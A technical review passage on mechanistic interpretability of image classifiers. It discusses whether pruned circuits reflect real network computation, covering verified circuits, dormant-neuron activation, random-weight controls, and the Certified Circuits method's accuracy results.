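In the MNIST row, the verified circuits are smaller than the others even though they have to tolerate a whole range of values. This is probably because replacement values from nearby images are close to the true ones, so the removed parts still supply much of their usual information. If the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing, the replacements equal the true values and even an empty circuit passes. Hadad and colleagues got one empty circuit in their minimality experiment and excluded it. When they shrank the MNIST neighbourhood from 0.01 to 0.005, the average verified circuit fell from 17.0 neurons to 11.3. A small patching-robust circuit may therefore be far from sufficient by itself.

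*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes early attempts at a much wider version of this test on language models, in which each removed part could take any value it had during pretraining. This version was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

Further evidence that the replacement value affects the result also comes from language models. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. ACDC kept 98 connections when it replaced activations with those from altered prompts. It kept 177 when it used zeros with the same threshold, and the larger circuit matched the model less well. But on two transformers built to carry out known programs, ACDC recovered the correct circuits perfectly with zeros and gave poor results with altered prompts.

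Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. In their own tests, seemingly small changes in procedure greatly changed a circuit's faithfulness score. They conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it.

### How far the proofs reach

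The largest of these networks has 72 parts to consider, and checking each one takes about 41 seconds on average for input robustness. The AlexNet channel that Hamblin and colleagues reduced to 13 kernels has 12,864 kernels upstream. One greedy pass over them would take six days at the same speed, but proofs about a network of that size would take far longer than 41 seconds each, if they finished at all. Hadad and colleagues expect verifiers to keep improving, but acknowledge that current ones are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

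Larger neighbourhoods are also a problem for small networks. When the permitted change per pixel on MNIST rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average input-robust circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. On TaxiNet, a change of 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. The guarantees still hold, but a circuit containing nearly the whole network explains very little about it.

The researcher also has to choose the tolerance in advance, and the proof doesn't establish which value is right. The choice has a large effect on what counts as the circuit. With the MNIST neighbourhood fixed at 0.01, verified circuits had 22.0 neurons at a tolerance of 0.5 and 12.3 at a tolerance of 3.0.

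The most important limit for anyone who wants "the bird circuit" is that each proof covers only three photographs and their near-copies. Another photograph of a bird differs from all three by far more than 0.015 in many pixels, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The proof also doesn't cover changes to the set of examples, which the certificates developed by Anani and colleagues address. A proof of agreement on every possible image would remove both limits, but Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small circuit with that property belongs to a class of problems thought to be even harder than the NP-complete search for a circuit that works on one input.

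## Whether a mask finds a computation or creates one

A circuit can reproduce the full network's output on every test image through a computation that the full network never performs. Deleting a part changes the inputs to later parts, which switches some of them on and others off. If the altered network happens to give the right answer, a search that checks only the output will accept it. The researcher may then explain the full network by a computation that only the masked network performs.

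### A small network with two routes

Suppose a network with four neurons computes a zebra score. Neuron $a$ responds to stripes and $s$ to grassland, and on one photograph both equal 4. In the next layer, $c$ passes on the stripe signal, while $b$ responds to grassland unless stripes suppress it.

| Neuron | Rule | Full network | With $a$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (stripes) | from the image | 4 | 0 |
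| $s$ (grassland) | from the image | 4 | 4 |
| $c$ | $\max(0,\, a)$ | 4 | 0 |
| $b$ | $\max(0,\, s - 2a)$ | 0 | 4 |
| Zebra score | $b + c$ | 4 | 4 |

In the full network, the whole score comes from the stripes, and $b$ has zero activation on this image. Removing $a$ sets $c$ to zero but also stops the suppression of $b$, which then produces the same score from the grass.

A search for a two-neuron circuit could return either $\{a, c\}$ or $\{s, b\}$. Both output 4, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them, although only the first describes how the network scored this photograph. A necessity test can't distinguish them either, because deleting either pair from the full network leaves the other to produce the same score of 4. Only their internal activations differ. Neurons $a$ and $c$ keep the activations they had in the full network, while the activation of $b$ rises from 0 to 4.

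The network does contain the grassland route and would use it for a photograph of grass without stripes. So $b$ might belong in a circuit for a whole class of images, even though it should not be part of an explanation of this image.

### Distillation Guided Routing

The concern is most pressing for methods that explain one image at a time. In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, introduced Distillation Guided Routing, which fits a separate set of gates to each image. (The same group later trained the class masks for AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50.) Every channel $k$ gets a gate $\lambda_k$ that multiplies its output, and the gates minimise

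$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k| \qquad \text{subject to } \lambda_k \ge 0$$

where $p_i$ is the full network's probability for class $i$ and $q_i$ is the gated network's. The first term rewards agreement with the full network, including its mistakes, and the second pushes the gates towards zero. The method works as follows:

1. Set every gate to 1, which leaves the network intact.
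2. Take 30 gradient steps on the one image, with $\gamma = 0.05$.
3. Among the steps at which the top prediction was unchanged, keep the gates with the lowest loss. If there were none, reset every gate to 1.

Wang and colleagues let the gates rise as high as 10, so that values above 1 can compensate for how gating changes the distribution of channel outputs. But a gate of 1.2 makes a channel stronger than it was in the original network.

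On VGG-16 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the method kept 13.5% of the channels on average. Step 3 guarantees that the top prediction never changes. Two baselines, which repeatedly removed the 2% of weights or channels with the smallest norms, kept about 89%. They had to stop as soon as the prediction changed and couldn't amplify the remaining weights or channels to compensate, which partly explains the gap.

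Wang and colleagues also removed the selected channels from the full network. Removing the 1% with the largest gates, or 0.13% of all channels, lowered accuracy from 70.8% by 34 percentage points. Removing the entire selection brought it close to zero. These selections therefore contain channels that the network needs. The test can't show that every selected channel matters, because removing a channel that is inactive throughout an image has no effect on the full network.

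### Dormant neurons in VGG-16

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, checked how many of the selected neurons had been dormant. To show how badly a search could go wrong, they also built a deliberately bad greedy algorithm:

1. Score every neuron by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, the same estimate that ActGrad uses.
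2. Remove the neuron with the lowest score, but skip any neuron whose score is zero.
3. Recompute the scores in the pruned network and repeat until few enough neurons remain.

The flaw is in step 2. An ordinary search would remove dormant neurons first because they score zero. This search keeps them and removes active neurons instead, until some of the dormant ones become active and take their place.

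They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons that the greedy algorithm kept were dormant in the full network. For Distillation Guided Routing with gates started at 1, the share was about 8%. It was higher when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1. Khakzar and colleagues tested random values because the original method starts the gates at 1 with no discussion of why.

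The initial gate values probably matter because they affect the gradients the gates receive. When every gate starts at 1, a dormant neuron outputs zero and changing its gate has no effect, so only the penalty acts on that gate, steadily closing it. Random gates disrupt the network from the first step, which activates some dormant neurons, and the optimiser can then make use of them.

The 69% figure shows only that a sparse network can match the original response while relying mostly on neurons that did not contribute to it, though nobody would use this algorithm to explain a classifier. The 8% figure is more relevant to practice and fairly reassuring about the original method. Khakzar and colleagues describe the method with a gate for each neuron, but Wang and colleagues gate whole channels, so the figure may not carry over exactly. A channel is dormant only if it is zero at every position,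 which should happen less often than a single neuron being zero.

A count of dormant neurons also combines those that stay inactive in the circuit with those that become active. Neurons that become active, like $b$ in the zebra network, can replace the original computation, while the rest make the circuit larger than necessary without changing what it computes.

### Selection by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing neurons by what they contribute in the intact network, and never rescoring them after pruning. They use two measures of the contribution of neuron $j$ to the response $f$:

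$$c_j = \left| a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} \right| \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

The first is the score the bad algorithm used, but calculated only once. The second uses 50 steps to approximate the average gradient as a layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values. Both give a dormant neuron a contribution of zero, so any cut-off above zero excludes it. In the zebra network, $a$ and $c$ each contribute 4 while $s$ and $b$ contribute nothing, so both measures select the stripe route.

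This is the opposite of the advice behind FORCE, which rescores after every round of pruning and so picks up parts that become important only after others are removed. Including those parts helps when training a sparse network, but a researcher explaining a trained network should leave them out. This may be one reason FORCE did no better than the one-shot scores when Hamblin and colleagues compared them on circuits.

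The new method's formulas guarantee that it avoids dormant neurons, so avoiding them is not evidence for the method. Khakzar and colleagues offer two other kinds of evidence. For one, they restricted the network to 2% of its neurons, selected for a photograph of figs, and generated an image that maximised the response. The image contained figs when the neurons were selected by contribution, and it was also meaningful when they were selected with gates started at 1. It looked like noise when the neurons came from the bad algorithm or from randomly started gates.

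They also used the selected neurons to make heat maps of the important pixels, then tested the maps by deleting those pixels and retraining the classifier, which should lower accuracy if the pixels matter. On CIFAR-10, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.741 when they applied the second measure directly to pixels and 0.574 when they applied it to neurons. Grad-CAM, a standard method for making such maps, scored 0.584.

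The heat maps are good evidence that the selected neurons respond to the right parts of the image, but not that they can produce the response alone. Khakzar and colleagues compute the maps with every neuron outside the selection held at its original value, so any selection, even an empty one, reproduces the original output on the image. Their method identifies neurons that mattered in the intact network, but a separate test is needed to determine whether those neurons are sufficient.

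### Whether a silent neuron contributes nothing

The remedy assumes that a dormant neuron has no part in the response. Khakzar and colleagues prove this for the Shapley value, the average change in the output when a neuron joins a group of others in its layer, taken over all possible groups. A dormant neuron's Shapley value is zero because leaving a neuron out means setting it to zero, and a dormant neuron is already at zero, so the next layer receives the same inputs either way.

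The proof depends entirely on using zero to represent absence. Khakzar and colleagues defend this choice for ReLU networks, where a positive activation means that a feature is present and zero means that it is missing. They consider zero a better baseline for neurons than for pixels, since a black pixel can itself be part of an object. This is reasonable, but a missing feature can still affect the classification. Suppose a dog neuron feeds directly into the dog score and averages 3 over all photographs. For one photograph, the neuron outputs 0 and the cat score is 2, so the dog score is 0 and the network classifies the photograph as a cat. If the neuron had its average value, the dog score would be 3 and the network would classify the photograph as a dog.

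The silent neuron therefore decides the classification when compared with its average, but selection by contribution can never include it. The analysis by Khakzar and colleagues covers one output at a time, so it doesn't cover competition between classes. Their method also doesn't account for active suppression. In the zebra network, $a$ gets its score only through $c$, although it also keeps $b$ silent. A researcher who wants to know why the network ignored the grass would need the connection between $a$ and $b$.

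A safer rule would allow dormant neurons into a circuit but require them to stay dormant on the images where they were dormant before masking. This rule would exclude the grassland route for the zebra photograph and keep the dog neuron available to explain a cat.

### Masks on networks that have learnt nothing

Checking activations shows whether a circuit departs from what the network did. Another control is to train a mask in the same way on a network with random weights, which has no learnt computation to find. This measures how much of a circuit's success comes from choosing the mask. If the masked random network performs well, the mask must have created the behaviour.

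Masks can make untrained networks classify images surprisingly well. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues froze small networks at their random starting weights and trained only a keep-probability for each weight, much as Csordás and colleagues did on trained networks. Zhou and colleagues also tried multiplying the surviving weights in each layer by the ratio of total weights to surviving weights, to make up for the lost signal. The table shows their best test accuracies. Guessing would give about 10%.

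| Network | Mask only | Mask and rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their edge-popup algorithm gives each weight a trainable score and keeps the top $k$% in each layer. It updates every score using the straight-through estimator, so a discarded weight can return. They applied it to a Wide ResNet-50 in which all the weights in a layer had the same magnitude but random signs. With 30% of its weights (20.6 million), the network reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. The trained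 Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%.

They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If a random subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of performing well, the chance that none of $S$ subnetworks does is roughly $(1-q)^S$, and $S$ grows extremely quickly with the width of the network. In line with this, accuracy rose with width even when they held the number of kept weights fixed. It was also highest when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where there are the most subnetworks to choose from. *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) cites theoretical work to further support the view that masking random weights can be as effective as training them.

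By the same arithmetic, choosing 13 kernels out of 12,864, as Hamblin and colleagues did for one AlexNet channel, takes about 145 bits of information. Choosing 30% of the weights in a Wide ResNet-50 takes about 60 million bits. The larger mask seems more worrying because it has room to store a learnt classifier, while a list of 13 kernels has almost none. Hamblin and colleagues also chose their kernels by a fixed ranking, without adjusting the choice to make the circuit perform better.

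### The random-network control

Lepori and colleagues applied this control to their odd-one-out tasks by repeating their mask training on randomly initialised ResNet50s, with the same settings they had chosen for the trained ones. The masks could still make a network perform the target subroutine, such as "inside", and not the other one. The same result had looked like evidence of a circuit in the trained networks, so a sufficiency test of this kind can't show that the network had learnt the subroutine. This also applies to the federated network's cat circuit, because a mask on an untrained copy might well match its score of 100% on cats.

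Removing the masked weights, however, left the random ResNet50s at chance on both subroutines. In half of the trained cases, the network without the circuit still did better on the other subroutine than on the circuit's own. Lepori and colleagues conclude that their main results reflect the trained networks and aren't an artefact of training masks.

That conclusion is plausible, but the removal half of the control is weaker than it looks. An untrained network presumably can't pick the odd one out, so it should perform at chance after almost any set of weights is removed. The control therefore can't measure how often a mask would cause selective damage in a network that has abilities to lose. A better comparison would be a network trained on a different task with the same kinds of images, which would have useful features but wouldn't have needed to learn "inside" as a subroutine.

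A mask may also create a new computation more easily in a trained network than in a random one. The trained network already contains detectors for edges, shapes and objects, and a mask could combine them in a way the network never does. So even if masks perform poorly on random weights, they could still create a new computation from trained ones.

Necessity tests are more informative than sufficiency tests here because they start from the intact network. If deleting a circuit removes one ability and spares others, the circuit held something the network was using. But if the ability survives, that doesn't show that the mask created the circuit, since the network may have another way to produce that ability.

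### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If removal alters the inputs to a circuit, it can also distort comparisons between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on language tasks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using two scores to compare pairs of circuits of the same size. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, with the signals outside the circuit replaced. The behavioural score measured how often the circuit gave the full model's answer (or, for one task, any valid answer) on 100 new prompts, with replacement signals always taken from other prompts. A pair counts as misranked when the circuit with the higher faithfulness score has the lower behavioural score.

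The first circuits were made by swapping components in and out of known ones, so no search method could have caused the errors. On a task that involves completing a year with a later one, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros, which is no better than chance. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

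The problem also affected circuits from four automatic discovery methods. On the four tasks with pretrained models, using signals from other prompts as replacements, the misranking rate ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of 0.9 to 2 percentage points. With 100 prompts, chance differences between the two sets of prompts could produce losses close to that size. Both scores also used the same kind of replacement here, so part of the disagreement may arise because one score compares probabilities and the other compares answers, but the results with zeros are harder to explain in these ways.

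Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion, in which the circuit runs on inputs it would not receive in the intact model. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, at least one restoration made the better circuit score higher on faithfulness, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it would help to know how often the same search overturns correct rankings.

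All the models were transformers: GPT-2 small, a four-layer model with only attention layers, and ten small models built to contain known circuits. The study included no image classifiers, but the problem plausibly applies to them because deleting a channel changes what later channels receive. Work on images also often uses zeros as replacement values, which had the highest overall misranking rates in this study. Hadad and colleagues found that many small image circuits stopped matching the network when the replacement values changed.

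The rates may not transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. A ReLU channel is normally zero wherever its feature is missing, so setting channels to zero may distort a convolutional network less than a transformer. But a plain convolutional network such as VGG-16 has no skip connections, so damage to one layer affects every layer after it. Repeating the experiment on image circuits of equal size would be straightforward.

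### The controls a convincing study would run

A study that claims to have found a computation in an image classifier should rule out that pruning created it. The table lists controls for this, with examples of image studies that ran them.

| Control | What it would reveal | Image studies |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the activations of the kept parts with those in the full network | Dormant neurons that woke up | Khakzar and colleagues counted neurons that had been dormant |
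| Train the same mask on random weights | Behaviour created by the mask | Lepori and colleagues |
| Remove the circuit and test other behaviours | A circuit the network doesn't use, or one that everything uses | Lepori and colleagues; Rajaram and colleagues |
| Remove equally many random parts | Damage that any removal would cause | Kwon and colleagues |
| Vary the replacement values | Agreement that depends on one choice | Hadad and colleagues |

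Khakzar and colleagues randomised the weights of a ResNet-50 and confirmed that their heat maps changed, but they didn't select neurons by fitting a mask to the random network. Lepori and colleagues tested both random weights and selective removal, but their masks set weights to zero throughout, and matching accuracy doesn't show whether the neurons in an "inside" circuit behave as they did before the mask. Hamblin and colleagues compared the activation of the target channel in each circuit with the original. This is stricter than checking a class label, but in the zebra network the grassland route would still pass, because the final score is 4 either way. To detect the difference, they would need to make the same comparison for the channels along the route.

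Comparing activations requires the least computation of these controls. It takes one extra pass through the full network and one through the circuit for each image, with no further training. For a mask trained on many images, the researcher should report results for each image separately, since a neuron can play a role in the full network's computation on one image and become active only because of pruning on another.

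## Whether class circuits hold up on changed images

A class circuit may depend on the particular photographs used to find it. If a researcher finds a dog circuit from photographs of dogs on grass, swapping a few of them for similar photographs shouldn't change the circuit much, and the circuit should still work for dogs in snow. Anani and colleagues argue that existing methods often fail both tests because they fit the circuit to the images at hand. Their method, Certified Circuits, keeps only the channels that a search selects almost regardless of which images it uses. Its mathematical guarantee covers changes to the set of images, whereas the guarantees of Hadad and colleagues cover small changes to the pixels of each image. The main reason to doubt the circuits it produces is that they are far more accurate on their own class than the network they came from.

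### A vote over a thousand circuits

Certification wraps around an ordinary discovery method. In the image experiments, the base method scores every channel on the images of one class and keeps the top share $K$ in each layer. For crocodiles, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Take 50 photographs of crocodiles. Delete each one with probability 0.6, independently of the others, which leaves about 20.
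2. Run the base method on the remaining photographs and note which channels it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, starting from the full 50 each time.
4. For each channel $v$, estimate the inclusion probability $p_v$, which is the chance that the base method selects it after a random deletion.
5. Mark the channel "in" if $p_v$ is above 0.95, "out" if it is below 0.05, and "abstain" otherwise.
6. Keep the "in" channels as the circuit and set all the others to zero, including those marked "abstain".

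The 1,000 runs only estimate $p_v$, so a channel needs more than 950 votes to pass. The statistical test allows a 0.1% chance of one or more errors across all the channels in the network, so a channel in ResNet-101 has to appear in roughly 980 runs.

Suppose one channel responds to teeth and scores high on nearly every crocodile photograph. Every run will include it in the circuit. Another channel responds to water birds and scores high only on the three photographs that contain a heron. Whether a run includes this second channel depends on how many of those three photographs remain after the deletions, so the votes from the runs are split and the method abstains on that channel.

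Each photograph's score stays the same across the thousand searches, so Anani and colleagues compute the scores once and reuse them. This cuts the time for one ResNet-101 circuit from about 17 minutes to 2.4 seconds.

### What the certificate proves

The guarantee comes from work on malware. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) designed a detector so that an attacker couldn't change its verdict on a program file by inserting, deleting or replacing a few bytes. The detector repeatedly deletes random bytes from the file, classifies what is left, and outputs the most common answer. Anani and colleagues use the same mathematics, with photographs in place of bytes, to decide whether a channel belongs in the circuit.

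The basic idea is short. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 photographs. In 60% of the runs, the random deletion removes that photograph anyway, and the base method sees exactly what it would have seen before. Only the other 40% of runs can come out differently, so $p_v$ can change by at most 0.4. With $r$ edits and a deletion probability of $p_{\text{del}}$, all the edited photographs disappear together in a share $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the runs, so $p_v$ can fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A channel that starts above a threshold $\tau$ therefore keeps its majority as long as

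$$\tau - \left(1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\right) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius, the number of edits that the guarantee covers. With the settings used for images, it is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{\log 0.55}{\log 0.6} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 1.17 \rfloor = 1$$

The next table shows why the guarantee stops at one edit.

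| Edits | Runs that cannot change | Lowest possible $p_v$, starting from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.31 |

The proof in Appendix A establishes only that the majority can't flip after the edit. The paper's theorem is stronger. It states that a channel marked "in" or "out" keeps that status, and the paper concludes that the whole circuit provably stays the same. But a channel at 0.55 still has a majority and is well below 0.95, so the method would mark it "abstain" and drop it from the circuit. The proof therefore rules out a move from "in" to "out" but not one from "in" to "abstain".

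Adding a single image can remove a channel from the circuit. Suppose the base method selects a channel in 96% of runs, and we add an odd photograph on which the channel's score is so negative that it is never selected when the photograph is present. In the 60% of runs without the photograph, the base method still selects the channel 96% of the time. Its inclusion probability therefore falls to $0.6 \times 0.96 \approx 0.58$, and the circuit loses the channel.

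At the paper's settings, this could happen to any channel. By the same argument, even an inclusion probability of 1 could fall to 0.6. To guarantee that it stayed above 0.95, the deletion probability would have to exceed 0.95, which would leave fewer than three of the 50 photographs in a typical run.

The weaker guarantee is still useful because, if one photograph changes, every channel in the certified circuit will still have a majority of the votes, whatever the new photograph shows. But fifty new photographs of crocodiles count as fifty edits, far outside the radius, so experiments are needed to test whether the circuit works on them.

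A higher deletion probability gives a larger radius, if there are enough images. The formula gives a radius of 11 for a probability of 0.95 and 59 for 0.99. But with 50 images and a probability of 0.99, about 60% of the runs would have no images left. Anani and colleagues found that with 50 images and $K$ fixed at 60%, accuracy dropped sharply beyond about three edits. With 500 images it was stable up to 11 edits. With 1,000 images, circuits certified for 59 edits still beat the baseline on every test set, though that certificate covers changes to only 6% of the images.

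### Accuracy on five sets of images

For the main experiment, Anani and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet classes at random and found a circuit for each in ResNet-101, using 50 images per class. The circuits could draw on 3,840 channels at the outputs of the network's four main blocks. The team then set all the channels outside each circuit to zero and measured target-class accuracy:

$$\text{cACC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{Y}} \text{CA}(C_c, \mathcal{D}_c)$$

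Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes, $C_c$ is the circuit for class $c$, and $\text{CA}$ is the share of the class's images $\mathcal{D}_c$ that the pruned network assigns to $c$.

Besides ImageNet itself, they used four sets of changed images:

- ImageNet-A has photographs of ImageNet classes that classifiers usually get wrong.
- OOD-CV shows objects in unusual settings, poses and weather. It covers only six classes.
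- ImageNet-C has ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, in this case a mild blur.
- ImageNet-O has pictures of things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, made ImageNet-A by filtering photographs. For the dragonfly class, they started with 81,413 photographs and removed any for which either of two ResNet-50 classifiers chose the correct class or gave it more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear, then picked 80 clear pictures by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the finished dataset correctly.

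The table gives the results from the final version of *Certified Circuits*, published at ICML 2026. The baseline is the ordinary top-$K$ circuit, and circuit sizes are shares of the 3,840 channels.

| Test images | Full network | Baseline circuit | Certified circuit | Baseline size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
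| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuit has about 1,290 channels, half as many as the baseline, and is 12 percentage points more accurate. On ImageNet-A, it is 34 points more accurate.

Two of the five rows give little evidence of how circuits perform on new photographs of a class. The ImageNet row uses the same 50 test images that were used to find the circuit. Those images come from ImageNet's validation set, which is also the source of the photographs in ImageNet-C, so the ImageNet-C row tests the circuits on blurred copies of the same images. ImageNet-A and OOD-CV are the rows that test whether a circuit carries over to other pictures of the same class.

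Anani and colleagues report each method at the circuit size where its accuracy peaks, and they find that peak separately for each test set. A researcher with only ordinary ImageNet photographs would have chosen a baseline circuit with 70% of the channels, which would score at most 60% on ImageNet-A. The choice of test set matters less for the certified circuit, because its best size is 34% of the channels on both ImageNet and ImageNet-A.

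### Other scores, another network and a simple majority

The large gains depend on how the base method scores channels. The table uses relevance, an estimate of how much each channel contributes to the output. When Anani and colleagues used mean activation instead, certification raised accuracy from 80% to 82% on ImageNet and from 20% to 36% on ImageNet-A. When they ranked the channels by activation within each image and combined the ranks, accuracy rose from 81% to 82% on ImageNet and from 24% to 28% on ImageNet-A. A preprint from March 2026 had reported a much larger gain for ranks on ImageNet, from 47% to 83%, but nearly all of it disappeared in the final version because the baseline rose to 81%.

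The results also depend on the network. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, certified and baseline circuits were within about two points of each other at their peaks on all five sets of images, possibly because removing parts does less damage there. The transformer's parts are outputs that each block adds to a running total, so removing one leaves the contributions of earlier blocks in place. In ResNet-101, setting a channel to zero at the end of a block also erases what earlier blocks contributed to that channel.

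To check whether averaging over 1,000 runs alone explains the improvement, Anani and colleagues also built majority-vote circuits from the same number of runs, keeping any channel that more than half of the runs selected. These circuits beat the baseline. But the strict threshold clearly matters, because the certified circuits beat the majority-vote circuits by a wide margin on all five sets, most of all on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV.

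The reason for the gain is less clear. The team suggests that channels with split votes tend to be spurious. But the threshold also changes how the circuit divides its channels between layers. A majority vote keeps roughly the same share of every layer, as the baseline does, while abstention can remove many channels from one layer and few from another. Testing top-$K$ circuits with the same layer sizes as the certified circuits would show how much of the gain comes from this difference alone. Anani and colleagues mention layer-by-layer budgets as a possible improvement to their method.

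### Circuits rediscovered on changed images

Besides testing fixed circuits on changed images, Anani and colleagues reran the search on each set of changed images and compared each class's new circuit with its ImageNet circuit. Certified circuits had a higher median intersection over union than baseline circuits, and the values varied less from class to class. The exception was ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely for both methods. The team concludes that certified circuits converge on an invariant core.

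Some of this stability would be expected whatever the circuits represent. When the images change a little, the channels near the cut-off are the first to enter or leave a top-$K$ circuit, and certification removes many of those channels. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 34% of the channels have an expected overlap of about 0.20, compared with about 0.54 for two selections of 70%. The comparison used the circuit size at which certified circuits had their largest relative lead in accuracy, so the result may not be typical of other sizes.

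The network's weights could also produce overlap. More than half of the 3,840 channels are in the last block, where each channel's average feeds directly into the class scores through fixed weights. A channel with a large positive weight into the crocodile score will tend to have high relevance for "crocodile" on any photograph that activates it. One way to test this would be to search for the crocodile circuit using photographs of teapots, while still measuring relevance to the crocodile score. If the result looked much like the ordinary crocodile circuit, the overlap would reflect the weights more than the images. The wide variation on ImageNet-O, whose pictures aren't supposed to show the class, suggests that the images matter for at least some classes.

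Anani and colleagues also measured stability across random seeds. They repeated the whole procedure 40 times for each of the 100 classes and compared every pair of circuits within a class. The mean intersection over union was 0.973, and even in the ten least stable classes no pair fell below 0.95. Only the random deletions changed between repeats; the images and the network stayed the same. The baseline uses no random deletions, so running it twice on the same images should give the same circuit. The result therefore shows that 1,000 runs are enough to keep sampling noise low, but it doesn't show that certified circuits are more repeatable than ordinary ones.

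### The argument that certified circuits capture the concept

Anani and colleagues believe that a channel whose selection depends on the exact images is probably responding to something incidental. Removing such channels should then leave a circuit closer to the concept itself, which would explain why the circuit is smaller, works on unusual photographs and changes less when discovery is repeated.

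They support this with feature visualisations of the channels in each group. In their crocodile example, the certified channels include one for teeth, while the method abstains on channels for bird cues that the baseline circuit kept. Given these visualisations, it seems unlikely that the vote is sorting channels at random.

But the bird channels may be spurious cues that got into the crocodile circuit because some of the photographs had birds in them. Or they may be the channels that the network uses to recognise birds, in which case removing them makes the pruned network less able to output the name of any bird. Accuracy on crocodiles would rise either way. The second explanation is why the circuit with only the cat channel got every cat right in the cat and dog example near the start.

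A stable vote also doesn't mean that a channel belongs to the concept. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers that associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. If nearly all the hummingbird photographs include a feeder, nearly every random selection from them will too, and a feeder channel could get as many votes as a channel for beaks. Random deletion can expose a cue that appears in a few of the photographs, but not one that appears in almost all of them.

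### A circuit that always outputs "crocodile"

Like the 100% score of the federated network's cat circuit, high target-class accuracy doesn't show that a circuit can tell its class from others, even when the images are changed. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would still score 100% on crocodile images from ImageNet-A, on blurred ones and on any others with that label, so it would appear to generalise perfectly.

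The measure is also highest for circuits that behave differently from the network. Keeping all 3,840 channels reproduces the network exactly and scores 78% on ImageNet, but removing two thirds of them raises the score to 95%. Anani and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of large circuits to "competing or spurious features". Spurious features are a flaw, but a classifier uses competing features to tell a crocodile from a log.

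On ImageNet-A, the circuits and the network can give the same answer on at most 13% of the images. The network is right on 7% and the circuits on 94%, so they can both be right on at most 7% and both be wrong on at most 6%. On OOD-CV, the limit is 27%. The circuits therefore don't explain the network's answers on these images. They might still show that the network contains good crocodile features that other channels normally outweigh, but only if the circuits can tell crocodiles from other things.

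The March 2026 preprint has some evidence on this. It also reports how often each circuit, run as a pruned network, correctly classified images from other classes. The figures below are for ordinary ImageNet images and differ slightly from those in the final version.

| Circuit | Size | Accuracy on its own class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 81% | 83% |
| Baseline, relevance | 70% | 86% | 67% |
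| Certified, relevance | 34% | 96% | 1% |
| Certified, activation | 61% | 84% | 65% |
| Certified, ranks | 69% | 83% | 79% |

Anani and colleagues treat a low figure in the last column as a good sign. They reason that if a crocodile circuit can still recognise spaniels, it must contain more than crocodile features. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the pruned network must assign the spaniel to one of 1,000 classes, and the last column doesn't show which. "Teapot" and "crocodile" both count as wrong answers, although only "crocodile" would be a failure of the crocodile circuit.

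A circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% in the third column and 0% in the fourth. The certified relevance circuits score very close to this, at 96% and 1%. The certified circuits that could still recognise other classes did only slightly better on their own class than the full network. In the preprint, the certified relevance circuits score 94% on their own class and 0% on the others on ImageNet-A, though the full network gets only 9% of the others right.

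These results do not prove that the circuits label every image with their own class. The published scores would look the same if a crocodile circuit recognised crocodiles by their features and labelled spaniels as lizards, tree trunks and frogs.

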